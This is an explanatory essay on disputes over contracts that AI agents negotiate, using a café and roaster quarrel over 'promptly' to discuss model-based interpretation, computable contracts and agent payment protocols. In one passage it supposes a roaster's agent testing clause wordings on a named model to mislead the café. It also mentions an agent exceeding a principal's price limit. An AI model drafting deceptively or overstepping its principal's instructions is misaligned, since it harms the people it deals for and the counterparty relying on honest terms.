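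Questioning an agent after the dispute begins is the least useful option. Hoffman notes that a model has no memory to consult and generates a new answer each time. A better method is to give the same model the original messages a hundred times and count its answers. If it interprets "promptly" as three days in 83 runs, the court learns how that model tends to interpret the word. This evidence is more like a survey than a witness's testimony, and the café's owner could still have meant the next day.

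The parties might prefer to keep most of this evidence out of court. Hoffman sketches a clause that would bar using prompts and reasoning logs to show what a term means. It would still allow them for matters such as fraud, the authenticity of the contract and whether an agent exceeded its authority. The clause would make disputes cheaper and protect secrets such as the $18 limit. But it would also exclude the owner's request for next-morning delivery, so the café should accept the clause only if the contract defines the terms that matter.

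### Asking a language model what the contract means

A court could also ask a language model to read the contract. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman tested how well this might work in *Generative Gap Filling*. They took real contracts, removed a term, and described a dispute the missing term would have settled. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four possible outcomes. The researchers knew what the parties had written, so they could mark the answers right or wrong, which is rarely possible in contract interpretation.

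The first three contracts came from court files. One dispute was over an agency's commission on a cancelled concert, and another was over a law firm's fee after its client settled alone. In the third, a manufacturer wanted payment for extra bottles it had made because a tea company had forecast needing them.

Guessing would have gotten 25% of the answers right. The 465 members of the public got 55% right, and the 48 lawyers and judges got 59%. Six language models, which each took the test 20 times, got 88%. The lawyers did worse than the public on the bottles. Many assumed that the tea company owed money only for signed purchase orders, which is a common arrangement but not the one in this contract.

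The models made a similar mistake when asked what price the manufacturer could charge. In the 84 runs where a model had answered the first question about the bottles correctly, it never chose the right price, and in 81 of them it chose the price printed elsewhere in the contract.

Much of the models' success came from knowing what such contracts usually contain. Given only a contract's title and the dispute, the models still got 68% right. General knowledge therefore accounted for 43 of the 63 points by which they beat guessing, and reading the contract itself accounted for the other 20.

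A larger test used 119 recent commercial contracts, and the models recovered 87% of the missing terms. They got 94% right when the term followed the usual legal or market practice and 60% when it didn't. A model sorted the terms into those two groups, so the figures are approximate. In a separate yes-or-no test, seeing the contract raised accuracy on the hardest disputes from 26% to 49%, still no better than chance.

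These results are encouraging for ordinary disputes, but they concern missing terms, and "promptly" is present but vague. The closest equivalent would be to ask a model what delivery time a contract like the café's would normally contain. The model might answer well if the deal is typical, but it would be less reliable if the café had bargained for something unusual, such as next-morning delivery from a roaster that normally delivers once a week.

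Critics also worry that a litigant can get a different answer by rewording the question. Arbel and Hoffman reanalysed results from one critic, Jonathan Choi, who had put reworded versions of five disputes to language models. They estimate that in two of the five, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at least 28% of the rewordings. They reply that people disagree with each other at least as much, and that the five disputes were unusually difficult. They would also treat a model's answer as evidence and leave the decision to a judge. A party relying on that answer would have to disclose the model, its version and the prompt, and the other side could run its own query.

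A panel of different models would provide less protection than it seems to. The six models in the larger test tended to fail on the same contracts, and all of them missed the same five terms, each of which appeared to reverse a usual practice. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six independent readers.

The objection is stronger when agents wrote the contract. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that their method assumes human authors. People trade one term for another, so the terms they write carry information about the ones they leave out. When agents write the terms, a court may use a model to recover the missing ones without learning anything about what a person wanted.

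Asking a model about a clause that the same model wrote is also circular. If both agents took "promptly" to mean three days, a copy of their model may well give the same answer. That answer could be right about what the agents meant, but the court would still need to decide whether the principals should have to accept it. A different model is a better check, but it may have learned from similar contracts and interpret terms the same way.

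Arbel and Hoffman propose a *choice-of-model clause*, in which the parties agree in advance which model's reading a court should consider. This stops each side from looking for a favourable model after a dispute begins. The clause should also specify the version, because Arbel and Hoffman would otherwise take a reference to a model to include its successors. For one-off deals such as the café's, they would have a court use a model only if the parties had agreed to such a clause.

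Naming the model in advance creates a new opportunity for manipulation. The roaster's agent could test fifty versions of the delivery clause on the named model and propose one that the café would take to mean quick delivery but the model would interpret as allowing a week. The café's agent could run the same test, but it would find the problem only if it included a question about delivery.

Both principals could guard against this by seeing the named model's answers to a few test cases, like those suggested earlier, before they sign.

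## Would contracts that a computer can execute remove the ambiguity?

A program can't apply the word "promptly" until someone replaces it with a time. If the café and the roaster wanted software to check their deliveries, their agents would have to choose a deadline, which would remove the ambiguity behind their dispute. But the café or the roaster might still be unhappy with the deadline the agents chose.

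A *computable contract* has some terms written so that a computer can apply them. *Computable Contracts* (Surden, 2012) describes firms that write certain obligations as data, instead of or in addition to ordinary sentences. Stock options suit this approach. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a fixed date, so a few values express nearly all of it.

According to Inari's *Computable contracts (Surden, 2012)*, checking whether someone has kept a promise means first understanding what the parties promised, then comparing that with what happened. Writing the promise as data completes the first step in advance, but the second still requires reliable facts, such as when the beans arrived. In an abstract reprinted in Adams Drafting's *Computable Contracts?*, Surden claims only that computers can make "prima-facie compliance assessments", which are first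 answers that further evidence can overturn.

A Ricardian contract, proposed in Grigg's *The Ricardian Contract*, is a single signed document that people can read like a paper contract and programs can search like a database. Grigg recalls in *Why the Ricardian Contract Came About* that in 1995 he needed a way to describe bonds that people could trade over the internet. A bond can have dozens of conditions, such as what happens if another company takes over the issuer, and many of them are too complex for a database field. Simple tags therefore mark only the few values that a program needs, and the rest remains legal prose.

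Every payment record includes a *hash* of the document, a short code calculated from its text that changes if anyone edits it. In the coffee deal, the hash would reveal the edit if the roaster changed "1 day" to "7 days" after signing. But it protects only the wording, so it wouldn't clarify a vague term like "promptly".

### Storing, evaluating and enforcing a term

Derivatives are financial contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Derivatives traders already have a working standard, the Common Domain Model (CDM), which their trade association, ISDA, developed. *AI4Contracts* (2025) describes the CDM as a machine-readable and machine-executable blueprint for trading and managing financial products.

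The CDM can represent agreements about collateral, the assets one trader gives another as protection against default. These agreements usually set a *minimum transfer amount* to avoid trivial transfers. *Resource-Efficient LLM Application for Structured Transformation of Unstructured Financial Contracts* (Mridul and Seneviratne, 2025) reproduces a clause that sets it at $5 million for each party. In the CDM, the clause becomes two entries, each with an amount, a currency and a party. Software can then work out that a demand for $6 million in collateral requires a transfer, while one for $4 million doesn't.

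A computer can do more or less with a term, depending on how much the parties leave to it.

| What the computer does | Coffee contract | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the term as data | Holds "1 working day" in a delivery field | Check each delivery and work out any price reduction |
| Evaluates the term | Calculates the reduction | Decide whether to apply it |
| Enforces the term | Pays the roaster the reduced price | Object afterwards if the result is wrong |

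Programs that enforce terms are often *smart contracts*, which run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. *SmartEval* (Goel, Capponi and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can't easily fix a bug in a smart contract once it is running, and cites two failures that caused losses of $60 million and $300 million. The café could avoid this risk by letting a program calculate price reductions without giving it control of any money.

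### "Promptly" as a rule

Suppose the agents replace "promptly" with the following rule. The monthly order of 50 kg costs $825 at $16.50 per kg.

```
ordered_at   = time the roaster's system receives the order
deadline     = 17:00 on the next working day
delivered_at = time the driver scans the beans at the café's door

if the driver came earlier and found the café closed:
    delivered_at = time of that earlier visit

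if delivered_at is after deadline:
    days_late = hours from deadline to delivered_at ÷ 24, rounded up
else:
    days_late = 0

reduction    = 5% × days_late, up to a maximum of 25%
amount_due   = $825 × (1 − reduction)
```

The café orders at 10:00 on Monday and the beans arrive at 10:00 on Friday. The deadline was 17:00 on Tuesday, so the delivery is 65 hours late, which the rule rounds up to three days. The café gets 15% off, or $123.75, and pays $701.25. Nobody has to interpret "promptly", but the café also lost $800 in sales, and the rule doesn't settle whether the $123.75 replaces a claim for those sales. The two sides could still go to court over the other $676.25.

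Suppose instead that the beans are just as late because a water main bursts on Tuesday morning and the police close the café's street until Friday. The rule's only exception doesn't apply, because the café was open and the driver never reached the door, so the program again deducts $123.75. The roaster would call this unfair. The café might reply that the driver could have parked around the corner and carried the beans. A court could consider both arguments, but the program has no input for either.

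To write the clause as code, the agents must choose one meaning, but the program would run equally well with any of the disputed meanings.

| Whose meaning the agents code | Deadline for a Monday order | Amount due for Friday's delivery |
|---|---|---|
| The café owner's | Tuesday, 17:00 | $701.25 |
| The agents' own | Thursday, 17:00 | $783.75 |
| The roaster's | The next Monday, 17:00 | $825.00 |

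If both agents take "promptly" to mean three days, they will probably write three days into the contract's code. That could leave the café's owner worse off than the vague word would, because the owner could have argued that "promptly" meant next-day delivery but would have little room to dispute an exact deadline of Thursday.

The rule also contains a choice that both agents may have missed. The deadline skips weekends, but the count of days late includes them. Beans due at 17:00 on Friday that arrive at 9:00 on Monday are 64 hours late, so the roaster loses 15% even if the café was closed all weekend.

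People who turn legislation into code face the same problem, and some of them use Catala, a programming language designed for law. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), coding the rules in Catala helped reveal an error in the software that France used to calculate family benefits. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) notes that researchers working on French housing benefits also found interpretive "micro-choices" through legal analysis and interviews, not by comparing the program's results with those of other software. So writing a rule as code can expose hidden choices, but someone who knows what the rule is for has to look at them. A café owner could do this by answering a few test cases, as suggested earlier, but probably not by reading the code.

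### How accurately do models translate clauses into code?

Language models translate standard, concrete terms well, especially when they have examples to follow. ISDA's *Benchmarking Generative AI for CSA Clause Extraction and CDM Representation* (2025) tested how well models convert clauses from collateral agreements into the CDM. ISDA tested eight models on 60 agreements in two rounds, one with information about how such clauses usually look and one without. The table shows the range of the eight models' scores, as Mridul and Seneviratne report them.

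| Clause | Without that information | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 85–98% | 88–100% |
| Rounding | 88–98% | 95–100% |
| Threshold (how much a party can owe before it must provide collateral) | 40–88% | 82–92% |
| Minimum transfer amount | 30–38% | 70–93% |

Without the extra information, the models often confused the minimum transfer amount with the threshold. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the problem could still affect the café. Two agents writing a single coffee contract may have no similar agreements to use as examples, whereas a bank has many.

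*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima et al., 2026) tested newer models on American tax forms, whose instructions are unusually concrete. Each model turned the forms into a program, which the researchers ran on tax returns that accountants had prepared. On the first attempt, GPT-6's program got 95% of the 2025 returns entirely right, Claude Fable 5.1's got 55% and Claude Opus 5.5's got 52.5%. When the models could run their programs on other worked examples and correct the errors, their scores rose to 100%, 92.5% and 95%, respectively. On the 2024 forms, however, the same method reduced GPT-6's score from 100% to 86.3%.

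Han and colleagues also compared 50 of Opus 5.5's rules with those in a reference program and found that seven differed. Opus was wrong in six of them. The seventh was a mistake in the reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000. Even a reference program can contain mistakes that people have missed.

Worked examples would help with the coffee contract too. An accountant can supply the correct answer for a tax return, but only the principals can decide whether a Thursday delivery should count as late.

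When the wording leaves more room for interpretation, different models write different rules. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine leading models turn ten provisions of EU law into decision trees. They used logic software to find cases where two models' versions gave different results. About half of the 304 pairs that were similar enough to compare differed in at least one case. For example, four models' versions of the EU's AI Act prohibited a police system that infers people's race from their faces, and four allowed it. Legal commentators also disagree about that passage. Another difference arose because one model mistakenly required two conditions where either was enough.

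The models saw only the provisions, without the guidelines and court decisions that a lawyer would check, so they might do better with more context. The method also can't find an error that all the versions share. It could still be useful in a negotiation. Two different models could each write the delivery clause as code, and software could show the principals the cases where the two programs give different results.

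Once people have checked a contract's translation into code, a computer can apply it very reliably. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (Sójka and Kowalczyk, 2026) used a model to translate the calculations in four commercial agreements into code. A smaller model then chose which clause to run for each event. This system got 99.5% of 400 simulated events right, compared with 82.8% for GPT-5.2, which read the whole contract each time. Most of GPT-5.2's errors came from a transport contract with 76 possible branches, where it got 46% of events right and the coded version got 98%.

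The 99.5% doesn't show how accurate the first translation was, because the process includes automated tests and a review by legal engineers. Sójka and Kowalczyk also work for the company that developed the system. They warn that if the model mistranslates a clause, the program repeats the error in every transaction until someone corrects it.

Missing terms are another risk. Goel and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, write 9,000 smart contracts from descriptions. About 87% of those checked were valid programs. Among the lower-scoring contracts, the most common fault was missing logic, at 35%. This is easy to overlook because a program can still run without an exception it should have included.

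### Disputes that code doesn't prevent

The Singapore case about ether is evidence that code would not remove disputes altogether, because parties do not always accept what a program calculates. Software made the trades, and the two companies still fought all the way to the Court of Appeal.

One objection is that nobody can foresee everything. After the burst water main, the agents could add an exception for closed streets, but a strike or a cyberattack might delay the next delivery. Each exception needs a reliable source of facts and makes the program more complicated. In Goel and colleagues' test, average scores fell from 87 out of 100 for simple contracts to 72 for the most complex ones.

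Supporters can reply that code doesn't have to cover everything. In a *hybrid contract*, code handles routine cases and ordinary text covers the rest. The text might let either side suspend a price reduction for two days by reporting an unforeseen event, after which a person would decide. The contract could charge a small fee for failed claims to discourage the roaster from doing this every time. This seems to suit the café, since most deliveries will be ordinary. A language model could suggest how to fill a gap, though *Generative Gap Filling* found this less reliable for unusual terms.

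Another objection is that people sometimes choose a vague standard on purpose. One reason, according to Inari's summary of Surden, is that flexible terms prepare a contract for unforeseen circumstances. Exact rules can also encourage people to meet them in unhelpful ways. To beat the 17:00 deadline, a driver might leave the beans in the rain at 16:55. A duty to deliver with "reasonable care" would cover this without anyone having to list it.

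Sójka and Kowalczyk acknowledge that their system can't represent a standard such as "reasonable care". But a program can include such a standard without evaluating it. The contract could name an arbitrator to decide whether the driver took reasonable care, and the program could use that decision to calculate the price. The parties might still disagree about what is reasonable, but they would know who decides and how much money depends on the answer.

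The text and the code can also conflict. Suppose the text gives the roaster three working days and the code gives it one. Grigg's design makes this less likely, because the program takes its values from the document that people read. He calls the principle that everything is settled by this document "the rule of one contract". The design works less well for complicated logic. If the text promises "a fair extension for events outside the roaster's control" and the code has no such exception, signing them together doesn't remove the conflict. *On the intersection of Ricardian and Smart Contracts* (Grigg, 2015) mentions Mark Miller's view that readable text and executable code are two halves of a "split contract".

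The parties can agree in advance whether the text or the code prevails. If the text prevails, the café's owner can rely on what they read, but the program may already have deducted money that the roaster then has to recover. If the code prevails, the result is more predictable, but a bug can become part of the deal, and the owner is bound by something they probably can't read. The café would usually do better to let the text prevail, with the program's result standing provisionally until someone challenges it. Two banks with staff to test the code might reasonably let it prevail for calculations.

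Such a clause can cause a new dispute. If the text still calls for delivery "promptly" but the code sets the deadline as the next working day, the roaster could argue that the two conflict and the looser text prevails. The café could argue that the code only makes the text more precise. To prevent this, the contract should state that the code defines the delivery time, and both principals should see that time in plain words before they agree.

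### What agents can already use

The American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, launched the Legal Context Protocol with the technology company Integra Ledger in June 2026. The press release, reproduced in Cejvan (2026), *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, presents the protocol as an open standard. The protocol's backers argue that deals between agents typically lack verifiable terms, a defined jurisdiction and a clear way to seek a remedy, according to The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol*.

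The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* says the protocol is meant to make legal terms easy to find, possible to verify and connected to the agents' transactions. In the coffee deal, this could prevent an argument about which version of the contract applied or where to take a complaint, but it wouldn't settle what "promptly" meant. The Association has a commercial interest in the protocol, since it earns fees from arbitration.

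Payment companies face the narrower problem of proving that a customer authorised what an agent bought. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed records called mandates. A shopper who is present signs a mandate listing the exact items and price, while one who wants an agent to buy something later signs a mandate setting conditions, such as a price limit and a time.

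If the café's agent accepted $19, a signed limit of $18 would be useful evidence that it had exceeded its instructions, and payment software could refuse the higher amount. But refusing a payment doesn't cancel a contract, so the café might still owe the money. And if the record included "prompt delivery", the owner's signature would prove only that they approved the phrase, not how soon they expected the delivery.

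In June 2026, the companies ClawBank and Shodai announced that agents had negotiated, signed and carried out a Ricardian contract without human involvement. As iProfesional reports in *Por primera vez, agentes de IA negociaron y firmaron un contrato* (2026), the companies say the agents agreed on the work, price, deadlines and conditions for acceptance. The agents then signed electronically and linked the document to a smart contract on Shodai's platform.

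This is the companies' account of their own products. If it is accurate, agents can complete every step from negotiation to performance. It is weak evidence that the terms would match what a principal wants. ClawBank's founder says he gave the agents one goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. Almost any deal would meet that goal, but the café's owner specifically wants coffee the next morning.
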